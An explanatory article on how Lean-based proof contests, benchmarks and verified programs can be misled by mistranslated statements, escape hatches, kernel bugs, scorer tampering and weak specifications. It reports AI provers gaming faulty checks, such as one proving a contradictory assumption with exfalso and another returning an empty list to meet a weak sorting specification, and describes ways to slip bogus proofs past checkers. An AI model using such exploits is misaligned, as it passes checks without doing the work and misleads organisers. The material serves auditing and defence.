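# How machine-checked proof contests can be misled: wrong specifications, checker bugs and altered tests

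## What a proof contest checks by machine, and what it takes on trust

In a machine-scored proof contest, organisers publish claims about mathematics or software in a formal language, entrants submit proofs in the same language, and a program called a checker accepts or rejects each proof. Nobody has to read the proofs, so organisers can judge ones far too long for a jury. But they can also announce a wrong result without noticing, because the checker examines only part of what makes an entry a good answer to their question.

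The proof contests described below use Lean, which is a proof assistant. Proof assistants are programs for writing and checking proofs, and others include Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle.

PutnamBench is a collection of problems from the Putnam Competition, a North American contest for undergraduates, with a public leaderboard for automatic provers. When Tsoukalas (2024) announced it, the provers he had tried could together solve only 1 of its 640 Lean problems, and he expected that some of the Lean translations still contained mistakes. The company Logical Intelligence claims on its page *Aleph prover* that its system has solved all 672 problems in the enlarged collection, at an average cost of about $74 each, and held first place as of 25 August 2026. If the claim is true, PutnamBench scores can no longer distinguish the best provers.

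A harder contest, lean-eval (also written LeanEval), opened in June 2026, according to Lean's own timeline. The problems on its *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* are difficult theorems that mathematicians have usually already proved on paper. In early September 2026, Axiom Math's system, Axiom Prover, ranked first with 264 problems solved.

Proof marketplaces add money to the same procedure. Someone who wants a theorem proved puts up a bounty, and whoever submits an accepted proof collects it. The recent ones are experiments. Fomin (2024), in *blockchain theorem bounties*, offered a smart contract (a program on a blockchain that pays out automatically) that ran on play money, and *Futarchy for Math* (2025) reports that he released his marketplace's code a year later. Brown, Kaliszyk and Urban, in *Agent Hunt*, simulated a market in which AI agents posted lemmas, put bounties on them and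 competed to prove them.

The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), which runs prize competitions on the data-science site Kaggle, does not check proofs by machine, though it is easily mistaken for a contest that does. Its progress prizes reward correct final answers. When Deleted User 968128 (2025), in *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund*, posted the standings of the third one on a Lean forum, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, an adviser to AIMO, replied that it had "nothing to do with Lean". AIMO Prize's *Big news! We launched a new competition* (2026) announced a newer round in June that asks for proofs, which human experts grade.

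### From an English sentence to a score

LeanEval's *Lean Eval*, the guide to that contest's code, uses a starter problem named `two_plus_two`. The English sentence is "two plus two equals four". In Lean such a problem looks like this:

```lean
theorem two_plus_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := by
  sorry
```

The part between the colon and the `:=` is the formal statement, the claim to be proved, written in the checker's language. The proof goes after the `:=`. For now that place holds `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, which the entrant has to replace. For this theorem, the entrant can replace it with `rfl`, which makes Lean check that both sides compute to the same thing.

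No machine checks that a formal statement means the same as its English version. Anyone can see that `2 + 2 = 4` does, but translating a theorem about seven-dimensional spheres may take a page of definitions. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a page of guidelines for people who claim a result, points out that it is easy to write down something complicated and name it `TheRiemannHypothesis` when it is not the Riemann hypothesis. It also warns against confusing a statement with its proof, since Lean lets anyone define and name the statement that 2 + 2 = 5 without proving it. Famous theorems have some protection because the maintainers of Mathlib, Lean's large shared library of mathematics, have reviewed the statements it contains. The organisers of lean-eval review new problems too. Their automatic tests require every statement to compile on two versions of Lean but, according to the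 guide, do not compare what the statement means on each.

Next, Lean's elaborator turns what a person writes into low-level terms. The text `2 + 2 = 4` doesn't specify whether the numbers are whole or real, or which operation the plus sign stands for. Without further instructions, the elaborator treats them as natural numbers and uses the addition that Lean's library has registered for that type. It reports an error if the text does not parse or tries to add a number to something that is not a number. However, it cannot tell whether the meaning it chose is the one the reader has in mind. If somebody registers a strange addition elsewhere in a long project, the line `2 + 2 = 4` can look the same but make a different claim.

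The elaborator also runs the proof instructions, such as `rfl`. These are called tactics, and they are small programs that build a proof. Tactics are one kind of metaprogram, which is code that runs while a proof is being built and can itself construct statements and proofs. Users can write their own.

The proof that the tactics produce goes to the kernel, the small core that decides whether Lean accepts it. In Lean's logic a statement is a type, roughly as "whole number" is a type in a programming language, and a proof is an object of that type. The kernel works out the type of the proof and compares it with the statement. In the example, the proof amounts to "a thing equals itself". The kernel computes 2 + 2, gets 4, and accepts the proof. This separation between tactics and kernel is the main reason to trust Lean. A faulty tactic can only produce a bad proof, which the kernel then rejects,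 as the introduction to Lean's manual explains. Users must still trust the kernel itself. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes the reference version as a C++ program, and like other C++ programs it can have bugs, including soundness bugs, which make a checker accept something false.

The last component is the scorer, the program that turns the checker's output into a contest result. LeanEval's *Submit* describes how lean-eval's scorer handles an entry. It takes the entrant's `Submission.lean` and any helper files in the folder of the same name, places them in a clean copy of the organisers' workspace, and ignores everything else the entrant sent, including altered copies of the build settings and of the challenge file, which contains the organisers' copy of the formal statement. Otherwise, an entrant could edit the challenge file to replace Mostow's rigidity theorem with `2 + 2 = 4`. The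 scorer then runs Comparator, a program that re-checks the proof and compares the statement it proves with the challenge file. A problem counts as solved if and only if Comparator accepts.

Other scorers offer weaker protection against cheating. Axiom Math's *verify proof*, the documentation for a fast checking service, warns that a creative adversary can use metaprograms to make the service accept invalid proofs. The company does not expect to change this, and recommends slower tools that run each proof in isolation to people who handle untrusted code.

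The trusted base is everything that must be correct for an accepted result to be true. For `two_plus_two` on lean-eval, it includes the organisers' translation, the definitions behind the symbols, the logic, the checkers, Comparator, and the sandbox that keeps the entrant's code away from all of these.

### Why one contradiction is enough

An axiom is a statement accepted without proof. Every proof system needs a few, and Lean lets its users add more, false ones included. The danger in a false axiom, or in a soundness bug, is that it seldom stays confined to one wrong theorem. Suppose a checker has accepted two statements that contradict each other:

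1. 2 + 2 = 4, and also 2 + 2 ≠ 4.
2. Because 2 + 2 = 4, the sentence "2 + 2 = 4 or the Riemann hypothesis is true" holds, since one half of it does.
3. Because 2 + 2 ≠ 4, that half fails, so the other half must hold: the Riemann hypothesis is true.

Lean has a built-in contradiction, `False`, that should never have a proof. If Lean accepts a proof of `False`, every statement follows from it, including the Riemann hypothesis and its negation. In a contest, someone with such a proof could win every problem. This seems to have happened to a short-lived market that paid bitcoins for proofs in Coq. As one mathematician remembered it, each time somebody found a new proof of `False`, all the open bounties were claimed at once.

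### Three levels of checking

*Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter of the official manual, the Lean Language Reference, describes a series of increasingly strict checks and the mistakes each one rules out. Anyone with a copy of Lean can use the first three.

The lightest check is a pair of blue check marks that the editor shows beside a theorem. They mean that the elaborator has interpreted the statement and the kernel has accepted a proof of it from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. This exposes an unfinished proof, a `sorry` in the theorem itself, and an accidental bug in a tactic. But the check marks still appear if the proof relies on a lemma that ends in `sorry`, or if an imported file has declared its own axiom. Building the whole project from the command line without errors or warnings gives the same assurance, provided, as the Lean community adds, that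 the build includes the theorem's file.

The command `#print axioms` looks further back. It lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. Three names are standard:

- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: from any type known to have a member, one may pick a member.
- `Quot.sound`: when a construction merges related objects, those objects become equal in the result.

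Any other axiom in the list needs an explanation. Lean records a missing proof as an axiom named `sorryAx`, which appears in the list even if the `sorry` is in a lemma that the proof uses only indirectly. A user-declared axiom appears under its own name. The list also shows native evaluation, which settles a claim by running compiled code and trusting the result, so anyone who accepts the proof must also trust Lean's compiler. Up to version 4.28, native evaluation appeared as `Lean.trustCompiler`. Since 4.29, the usual native-evaluation tactics add a separate axiom for each computation.

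A program should read this list of axioms, since a person can misread it. In the discussion *Cheating detection in Lean?* (Baliuka, 2023), one participant declared a false axiom whose name looks identical to `propext` on screen but has a Greek omicron in place of the letter o.

The axiom-printing command has a deeper gap, which *PSA about trusting Lean proofs* (Limperg, 2023) made widely known. Lean keeps a record of everything declared so far, called the environment. Limperg showed that a metaprogram can add a theorem to the environment without sending it to the kernel. Later proofs can then use the theorem, because Lean does not recheck what is already in the environment. Limperg added a bogus proof of False this way. When Buzzard ran the command on a theorem built from this proof, it reported that the theorem depended on no axioms. He objected, asking what would happen if he finished his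 formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and somebody accused him of cheating like that.

Participants disagreed about how serious this was. Mario Carneiro, who had known of the gap for some time, did not consider it a soundness bug, since the logic was intact and the metaprogram had only bypassed the check. Eric Wieser worried that even well-meaning people might write code that added unchecked declarations by accident. The distinction matters little for a contest, because an entry that never passed through the kernel has not been verified.

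By the next morning Scott Morrison had a prototype that sent every declaration in a finished file through the kernel again, and it caught Limperg's example. lean4checker, the third level, uses this approach. According to lean4checker's *Deprecated*, a notice on the tool's old page, Lean has included the tool since version 4.28.0 under the name `leanchecker`. The tool catches metaprograms that bypass the kernel and some faults in Lean's bookkeeping, such as those that occur when Lean processes several proofs in parallel.

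The checker can still be misled in three ways. It uses Lean's own kernel, so a kernel bug that let a false proof through the first time can do so again. It reads the stored files without validating their format, so a deliberately malformed file may get past it. It also runs only after the build, when any code in the entry has already run. Lean's metaprograms can do whatever an ordinary program can, so a hostile entry may by then have tampered with the machine, including the checker. The Lean Language Reference says that no further check is meaningful after such a compromise.

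### Honest and malicious proofs

How far up this scale one must go depends on where the proof came from. The manual calls a proof attempt honest when it aims to create a valid proof. Honest code may contain any number of mistakes, but nothing that clearly serves only to get round the system. Malicious code goes out of its way to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the machine. The manual puts "un-reviewed AI-generated proofs and programs" in the malicious class.

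The manual's definition makes sense without any assumption about what an AI system intends. A prover that searches for whatever the checker accepts may find a way around the check instead of a proof, and nobody knows which it found until somebody reads the output. The lean-eval leaderboard ranks models, and its submission form records which model or system produced each proof. By the manual's definition, an AI-written entry there counts as malicious unless a person has reviewed it. The manual lists high-reward proof competitions and proof marketplaces among the cases where the first three levels are not enough, and recommends Comparator together with an external checker, a separately written program that re-checks Lean's proofs.

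### Where a result can go wrong

Baliuka, a newcomer to Lean, had asked how somebody might fake a prize-winning proof of the Riemann hypothesis with millions of lines that nobody wants to read and a short file that supposedly summarizes them. He listed extra axioms, misleading macros, a redefined hypothesis, an altered copy of Mathlib, a mistake in Mathlib's own definition, and a bug in the kernel. He was willing to let a cheat who used a kernel bug keep the prize. These possibilities, and others raised since, arise in four places.

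- The statement may differ from what the organisers meant, through a slip in translation or because someone has changed the meaning of a symbol. In Limperg's thread Buzzard thought this the easy part, since the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is short and anyone can read it. Wieser answered that the hidden definitions behind a short statement often run to thousands of lines.
- An escape hatch, meaning a language feature that lets a claim pass without a full proof, may carry the entry through. Axioms, `sorry`, native evaluation and unchecked additions to the environment all belong here. They have honest uses, so a contest has to decide which of them it allows.
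- The checker may be wrong. The release notes in the Lean Language Reference list several soundness bugs that version 4.33.0 fixed in the kernel, some of which could also mislead Comparator when no external checker ran beside it.
- The scorer may report a win that the checker never granted, or run the checker on the wrong file, against an altered library, or on a machine that the entry already controls. Wieser told Baliuka that merely importing an untrusted file can run code able, in principle, to interfere with the memory in which the kernel works.

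## Benchmark problems that did not say what was meant

A proof can pass every check described so far and still settle the wrong question, because the kernel checks it only against the formal statement. Most of the evidence for this comes from benchmarks, the collections of Lean problems that developers use to compare their provers. A faulty translation that drops part of the conclusion makes a problem easier, while one that drops an assumption makes it harder or even false. If the assumptions contradict each other, a prover can solve the problem without doing any of the mathematics in it.

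### Assumptions that contradict each other

A theorem is vacuous if it is true only because its assumptions contradict each other or because its claim leaves nothing to prove. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes an example from CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems. The benchmark's maintainers have since corrected the example. The original problem, from the 2011 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), concerns an endlessly repeating word made of the letters a and b, whose smallest period N is greater than 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that at least n shorter words of a certain kind occur in it.

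To express that N is the smallest period, the translator wrote that no natural number below N is a period. Here is that assumption in front of a different conclusion:

```lean
theorem two_plus_two_is_five (W : ℤ → Fin 2) (N : ℕ) (hN : 0 < N)
    (hmin : ∀ N' < N, ¬ Function.Periodic W N') :
    2 + 2 = 5
```

`W` gives the letter at each position of the word, and `hmin` is the translator's assumption. A number is a period if moving the whole word along by that many places leaves it unchanged. The proof takes three steps:

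1. N is positive, so 0 is a natural number below N. By `hmin`, 0 is not a period.
2. Moving a word along by 0 places changes nothing, so 0 is a period.
3. This is a contradiction, and from a contradiction 2 + 2 = 5 follows, like everything else.

The kernel correctly accepts this proof. No word satisfies the assumptions, so the theorem is true but doesn't apply to any word. The same steps prove the Olympiad problem, since none of them depends on the conclusion. The translator forgot to require that N' be positive, which a human reader would assume.

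### Subtraction that stops at zero

A function in Lean has to return a value for every input, including inputs that make no sense on paper. For example, 2 − 3 is 0 in the natural numbers, and any number divided by 0 is 0. Regular Lean users know this, but a translator who copies a formula from a textbook can easily change its meaning.

Problem 5164 in FormalMath, a benchmark of 5,560 problems, compares two sets. M contains the numbers a² + 1 and N contains the numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. Since b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1, N contains everything in M and also the number 1. The task is to prove that M is a proper subset of N. But the Lean version does the subtraction in the natural numbers:

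| b | b² − 4b + 5 on paper | b² − 4b + 5 in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |

M still starts 2, 5, 10, but N now starts 5, 10, 17. Because N no longer contains 2, N is a subset of M rather than the reverse, and the formal statement is false. Every prover, however good, fails on this problem.

Division by zero can do the same. The claim that 1/x is never 0 is true on paper but false in Lean, where 1/0 = 0. Often, though, the convention only makes a proof longer. One problem in miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition problems, gives the equation 2 + 1/(1 + 1/(2 + 2/(3 + x))) = 144/53, and the prover must derive x = 3/4. On paper, x = −3 is excluded because it would mean dividing by zero. Lean allows it, and the left side equals 8/3. The two other values excluded on paper, −4 and −11/3, give 3 and 2. None of these is 144/53, so the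 theorem is still true, but a proof has to deal with the extra cases. In *ProverBench*, a Lean forum thread that Rute (2025) opened about a different benchmark, Deming Xu reported failing to get a DeepSeek model to prove the theorem.

### A prover that found the contradiction

The same thread contains the clearest case of a prover benefiting from a bad statement. The miniF2F problem `mathd_algebra_275` gives the equation (⁴√11)^(3x−3) = 1/5 and asks for the value of (⁴√11)^(6x+2), which is 121/25. A widely used Lean version wrote the fourth root of 11 as 11 to the power `(1 / 4)`. Sébastien Gouëzel pointed out that Lean evaluated this exponent as natural-number division, which rounds down, here to 0. Eleven to the power 0 is 1, and 1 to any power is 1, so the assumption became 1 = 1/5.

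Thomas Zhu noticed that DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had released in April 2025, had "solved" the problem with `exfalso`, a tactic that replaces the goal with `False`. A rival system, Kimina-Prover, missed the contradiction and got no point. Zhu suspected that DeepSeek's model had learned to recognise faulty statements during reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many proofs and is rewarded for the accepted ones. One example is weak evidence for that, and a prover that routinely simplifies its assumptions will find the contradiction anyway, because Lean's ordinary arithmetic tactic derives it from the assumption in a single step.

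Alongside the model, DeepSeek published its own benchmark, ProverBench, which has 325 problems, 15 from a recent American competition and the rest from textbooks and tutorials. Before looking at the problems, Rute worried that they would be full of errors, as other recent benchmarks had been, and participants confirmed this in less than a day.

Some problems were false before anybody translated them. One was to prove that every real number α has infinitely many fractions p/q, with p and q positive, within 1/q² of it. That fails for α = −2, since every positive fraction is more than 2 away. In another problem, the translator used the letter `z` outside the part of the formula that defined it. Lean's auto-implicit feature was switched on, so Lean added `z` as a new variable instead of reporting an error. This changed the claim that 4kxy − 1 never divides xᵐ + yⁿ into the claim that 4kxy − 1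 divides no positive integer, which is false because it divides itself.

Alex Meiburg found that about a third of the files declared axioms. One problem gives a linear function T with T(1, 0) = 3 and T(0, 1) = −5, and asks for a proof that T(x, y) = 3x − 5y. The translator had turned the two given values into axioms about *every* linear function T. The zero function is linear, so the axioms imply 0 = 3, and Eric Wieser derived `False` from them in one line. Not all the axioms were this bad. According to Zhu, some were just part (a) of a two-part question, assumed so that the prover could work on part (b).

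Rute thought that DeepSeek's model might have raised its ProverBench score by exploiting such contradictions, though nobody in the thread showed that it had. A scorer that rejects non-standard axioms would prevent this, but it would also make the problem impossible to solve. Without the axioms, the statement to prove would be that every linear function equals 3x − 5y, which is false.

### Which miniF2F?

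Harmonic, a company that builds provers, had already fixed `mathd_algebra_275` in its copy of miniF2F when the Lean forum discussed it. Kimina's developers merged Zhu's correction into their copy the same day. Separate fixes like these left the benchmark with many versions. OpenAI published the original for Lean 3, Kaiyu Yang maintained a port to Lean 4, and the group Numina hosted the version that Kimina used. Harmonic cleaned up the statements most thoroughly but also changed which problems belonged to the test set, so hardly anyone else adopted its version. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (2025), Rute begged DeepSeek not to make another version without consensus. Justin Asher replied there within hours that he had just combined Harmonic's statements with the original test set. Ammanamanchi and colleagues complain that papers often do not specify which version they used.

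In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) compared the English and formal statements of the benchmark's 488 problems and found discrepancies in more than half. They corrected over 300 statements and published two new versions. In v2s ("simplified"), the English and Lean statements agree, and the answer is usually given. In v2c ("competition"), IMO and American competition problems keep their original wording, so the prover has to find the answer or pick it from several options.

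They then tested provers in a setting closer to a real Olympiad. Kimina's translation model turned each English problem into a Lean statement, a prover tried to prove it, and human experts judged whether the statement matched the original problem. The percentages below cover the 244 test problems. The rows marked "strict" give no credit for statements that the experts considered oversimplified.

| Prover | Original miniF2F | v2s | v2c |
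|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 69.7 | 63.5 | 55.7 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 60.2 | 62.3 | 56.1 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, strict | 40.2 | 60.2 | 52.5 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B, strict | 35.2 | 58.6 | 52.0 |

DeepSeek's model leads by 9.5 points on the original version but trails by 0.4 points, or one problem, on v2c. The first comparison therefore largely measures which model does better on simplified problems, rather than mathematical ability. The scores also depend on the translation model, so they are not directly comparable with published miniF2F results.

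Corrections can raise scores too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems they had shown to be unprovable and repaired them by hand. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B had solved none of the originals, but solved 3 and 2 of the repaired versions, respectively. In ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, repairing the weakened statements lowered the pass rates by contrast. A benchmark can contain both kinds of error, and their effects on the score can partly cancel out, so a plausible score is not evidence that the problems are stated correctly.

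### Auditing the proofs instead

One can also start from the proofs that developers publish. Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, in *ProofGate*, an audit from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, combine four checks into one score:

- an inspection of the axioms that each proof uses;
- a search for banned tactics;
- an attempt to refute the statement with a counterexample;
- a score for how closely the formal statement matches the English.

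The audit covered 438 miniF2F proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from Kimina-Prover-72B. None contained a `sorry`, and none used an unexpected axiom if Lean's compiler is trusted. Under the stricter rule that excludes the compiler, all of DeepSeek's proofs and 186 of Kimina's passed. The other eleven used native evaluation. The audit could not cover a third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, because its "released proofs" were the benchmark's own statements with `sorry` in place of the proofs.

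The match with the English was much worse. Yang and colleagues used a language model that compares the meaning of two texts, and it flagged 15.2% of the DeepSeek test items as misaligned. This method is poorly suited to telling a rational 1/4 from a rounded one. The figure is within 1.2 percentage points of a rate that human experts found in another project, ReForm. That makes the overall rate more credible, but the two methods could still have flagged different items.

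The clean result for axioms also means less than it seems to. A vacuous theorem such as `mathd_algebra_275` can be proved with `exfalso`, without any special axiom or suspicious tactic. Such a theorem has no counterexample either, so finding it requires a separate test of whether its assumptions can all hold. Rute had listed a miniF2F proof by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with a `sorry` that Lean 4.9 failed to report, so either the released set didn't include that proof or the audit missed it. An audit of successful proofs cannot find problems whose statements are false, because those have no proofs to inspect.

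### Erdős problem 124

In most of these cases, somebody mistranslated a clear English problem, but Erdős problem 124 existed in two English versions. It is one of the many questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open and that Thomas Bloom collects on the Erdős Problems website. In late November 2025, word spread that Aristotle, Harmonic's prover, had solved problem 124 by itself. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Harmonic's co-founder Vlad Tenev, who announced that mathematical superintelligence was getting closer by the minute.

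The problem starts with a few different whole numbers, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each number d, add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Each starting number gives a list of its powers, in this case 1, 3, 9 and so on, then 1, 4, 16, then 1, 7, 49. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number can be written as a sum of entries from the lists, with each entry used at most once.

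*Erdős Problem 124*, in Google DeepMind's collection of formally stated conjectures, now separates two versions. Aristotle solved the one that Erdős published alone in 1997, in which the lists begin with 1. The harder version comes from *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers* (Burr, Erdös and colleagues, 1996). Its lists leave out 1 and begin at some higher power, and the starting numbers must have no common factor. Without that last condition, three even starting numbers would produce only even sums.

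The 1s make the problem easy because of a known result called Brown's criterion. Put all the entries in increasing order. If the first is 1 and no entry exceeds the sum of the earlier ones by more than 1, then every positive whole number is a sum of distinct entries. To check this, take any entry x:

1. For each d, the earlier entries are 1, d, d² and so on, up to the last power before dᵉ, where dᵉ is at least x.
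2. They add up to (dᵉ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1).
3. Adding this up over all the starting numbers gives at least x − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1.

So x exceeds the earlier sum by at most 1, which completes the proof. Without the 1s, each sum in step 2 is smaller by a fixed amount, and the argument fails.

In the forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who knew the Erdős problems to confirm the statement "before everyone goes crazy". Bloom did so a few hours later. He judged that Aristotle had correctly solved a question that Erdős had asked in at least one place. He thought it was the easier of the two versions and about as hard as a competition problem. The proof did not appear to address the harder version. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have known the easy solution and written the problem down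 wrongly in 1997. But the 1996 paper does not mention the easy solution, which Bloom took as weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. Terence Tao, also quoted by Mindplex, said more definitely that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues count this as a misformalisation that nobody noticed until the AI found a trivial proof. Bloom places the error earlier, in Erdős's own text or in the choice of which text to formalise. A contest reviewer who compared the Lean statement with the 1997 wording would have approved it, and would have needed to know the 1996 paper to object. Tao reported that the original formulation of Erdős problem 728 also allowed unwanted "trivial" solutions.

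### When the entrant supplies the answer

Many problems ask for an answer, such as a number, a formula, or a yes or no, as well as a proof. If the organisers write the answer into the formal statement, they give away part of the solution. Otherwise they must leave a gap for the entrant to fill, as v2c does for some problems. The documentation for Lean's *Comparator*, the program that judges lean-eval entries, calls this gap a definition hole and shows how an entrant can abuse it.

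Suppose the organisers want to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. They leave a hole named `ChallengeSolution`, which the entrant should fill with `True` or `False`, and ask for a proof that the Riemann hypothesis holds if and only if `ChallengeSolution` does. An entrant can define `ChallengeSolution` as the Riemann hypothesis. The theorem then becomes "the Riemann hypothesis holds if and only if the Riemann hypothesis holds", which has a one-word proof.

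Comparator accepts this because the hole has the right name and type, the answer and the proof use only permitted axioms, and the kernel accepts them. Requiring the answer to be equal to `True` or `False` would not fix the problem, because Lean's standard axioms imply that every proposition is equal to one or the other. An entrant could prove this about the Riemann hypothesis without knowing which it is. The organisers want an answer written in a particular form, but the theorem does not describe the answer's text.

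The same trick works for numbers. An IMO problem from 1981 defines a function f and asks for f(4, 1981), so "f(4, 1981)" is a correct answer with a trivial proof. The miniF2F version avoids this by asking a related but different question, for a rule that gets from each value f(4, y) to the next. Some holes are harmless. If the task is to name any number greater than 37 and prove that it is greater, every accepted answer is a good one. Since a program cannot tell the harmless holes from the others, the documentation requires an additional verifier, possibly a human, for every hole.

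### How common the errors are

Provably broken problems are fairly rare in these benchmarks. Ospanov and colleagues found 16 unprovable statements in miniF2F, about 3% of the total. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, which contain 10,318 problems in total, with many duplicates. The checks produced 398 findings of serious faults, each with a machine-checkable certificate. Of these, 208 were in ProverBench, mostly because of its axioms, and 141 were in FormalMath. Harmonic's miniF2F had none.

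Statements that are provable but differ from the original are much more common. By Ospanov's count, they make up more than half of miniF2F. ProofGate, which used a cruder test, found them in about 15% of its DeepSeek items. The rate can be even higher when a machine translates the problems. In *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), people inspected the proofs obtained from a small translation model's output and judged only about 43% of them faithful to the original question.

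Fixing the errors is also hard. Ospanov and colleagues describe every theorem in their corrected versions as correct and provable, but the later audit certified eight faults in each version, including three counterexamples. Automatic reviewers are of limited help. An AI judge approved 97.5% of one translation model's statements for the original miniF2F test set, while human experts approved 62.7%. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for known kinds of error, it caught 91% of them, but only about a quarter of its reports were correct.

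Audits of benchmarks can also contain mistakes. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list a linear algebra exercise as defective because the translator left out the assumption that a vector space has finite dimension, which they believe the theorem needs. The theorem is true without that assumption, because the axiom of choice, which Lean has, supplies the required subspace in any dimension.

Provers can help find misstated problems, because a surprisingly short proof is a good reason to reread the statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention two more Erdős problems in which Aristotle exposed a missing hypothesis and a condition on the wrong variable. Correcting a benchmark later is good enough, since everyone can rerun the test, but a marketplace may already have paid the bounty. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, argued for publishing challenge files for open problems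 so that everyone works from the same statement, but warned that the statement might be misformalised.

High scores do not show that a benchmark's formal statements match the intended problems. If Logical Intelligence's system really has proved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, then none of those formal statements is false, provided Lean's logic is consistent. But the system would also have proved any statements that were vacuous or oversimplified.

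## Verified programs that met too weak a specification

A contest can score software in the same way as mathematics. The formal statement is then a specification of what a program must do, and an entry is a program with a proof that it meets the specification. Most specifications have a precondition, which states what the inputs must satisfy, and a postcondition, which states how the output must relate to the input. The checker compares the program only with these conditions, so a useless program can win if the postcondition omits a requirement or the precondition excludes every input.

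### Sorting a list by throwing it away

Suppose the task is to sort a list of whole numbers, and the organisers require only that the output be in ascending order. This Lean program qualifies:

```lean
def sortList (l : List Int) : List Int := []

theorem sortList_sorted (l : List Int) :
    (sortList l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
```

The postcondition, `Pairwise (· ≤ ·)`, requires that no element be larger than a later one. The program ignores its input `l` and returns the empty list `[]`. This list has no elements that could be out of order, so it meets the postcondition and the kernel correctly accepts the proof.

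The organisers forgot to require that the output be a rearrangement of the input, containing each number the same number of times. In Lean this is `(sortList l).Perm l`. Every list of numbers has exactly one sorted rearrangement, so requiring the output to be both sorted and a rearrangement determines it. For the input [3, 1, 3], the output has to be [1, 3, 3]. Requiring only that the input and output contain the same numbers would be too weak, because a program could drop the second 3.

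An AI model has produced almost exactly this empty-list program. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs, a task they call vericoding. One specification was meant to describe sorting a list and removing the duplicates. It came from *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 161 programming problems whose specifications, according to its abstract, do not allow vacuous solutions. Besides being sorted, the output had to meet this condition for every number x:

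- x is in the output if and only if x is in the input and occurs exactly once in the output.

If the output is empty, both halves are false for every x, so the condition holds. The model returned the empty list and proved it correct. The condition excludes repeated numbers and numbers not in the input, but it doesn't require any input number to appear. Returning only the smallest number would also have satisfied it. The task file included an example with the correct answer, 0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123, but the example was in a comment, which Lean ignores.

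Even the full sorting specification becomes vacuous if the precondition is impossible. Suppose the organisers want to restrict the task to non-empty lists without duplicates, and write this:

```lean
theorem sortList_correct (l : List Int) (hne : l ≠ [])
    (hdistinct : ∀ x ∈ l, ∀ y ∈ l, x ≠ y) :
    (sortList l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (sortList l).Perm l
```

The empty-list program meets this specification too:

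1. By `hne`, the list has some element x.
2. `hdistinct` covers every pair of elements x and y, including the pair in which y is x itself. So x ≠ x.
3. That is a contradiction, from which both postconditions follow.

The organisers forgot to say that x and y must be at different positions, much as the translator of the Olympiad problem about words forgot to exclude a period of 0. In ordinary software development, such a mistake usually comes to light when someone tries to call the function from verified code and finds its precondition impossible to prove. A contest entry may never be called, so the mistake can go unnoticed.

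A precondition that can be met may still exclude the cases that matter. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a LessWrong post by engineers who write machine-checked proofs, describes a proof that a translation from Python to Lean preserves the meaning of every program. The engineers consider the proof basically useless if it assumes that the Python program terminates.

### lean-zip

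Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a Lean implementation of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved theorems about it. In April 2026 the program attracted attention for bugs that these proofs had not ruled out. Gopinathan (2026), in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, took the announcement by Leo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, to mean that lean-zip had no implementation bugs.

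One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing any input of less than 1024³ bytes (about a gigabyte), at any compression level, and then decompressing the result returns the original data. This is a strong guarantee against data loss, but a "compressor" and "decompressor" that both returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it. The theorem also doesn't cover files made by other compressors. Other proofs in the project deal with the compressed format, its coding scheme and its checksum.

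Gopinathan removed the theorems, the documentation and the optional links to the original C library, then asked a Claude agent to look for faults. He did not tell the agent that the code was verified, in case it gave up early. The agent relied mainly on fuzzing, which runs a program on many automatically varied inputs and watches for crashes. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and executed the code 105,823,818 times. The agent also wrote 48 malicious files by hand, modelled on known zlib vulnerabilities, and used tools that detect memory errors. The search found four inputs that crashed the program, and two bugs.

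One bug in lean-zip's archive reader allowed a denial of service. A ZIP archive records the size of each compressed file in it, and the reader requested that much memory without comparing the number with the actual size of the archive. A 156-byte archive with a recorded file size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The standard `unzip` program makes this comparison and handles the file without trouble. The lean-zip project had no theorems about the archive reader, so its proofs did not rule out the crash.

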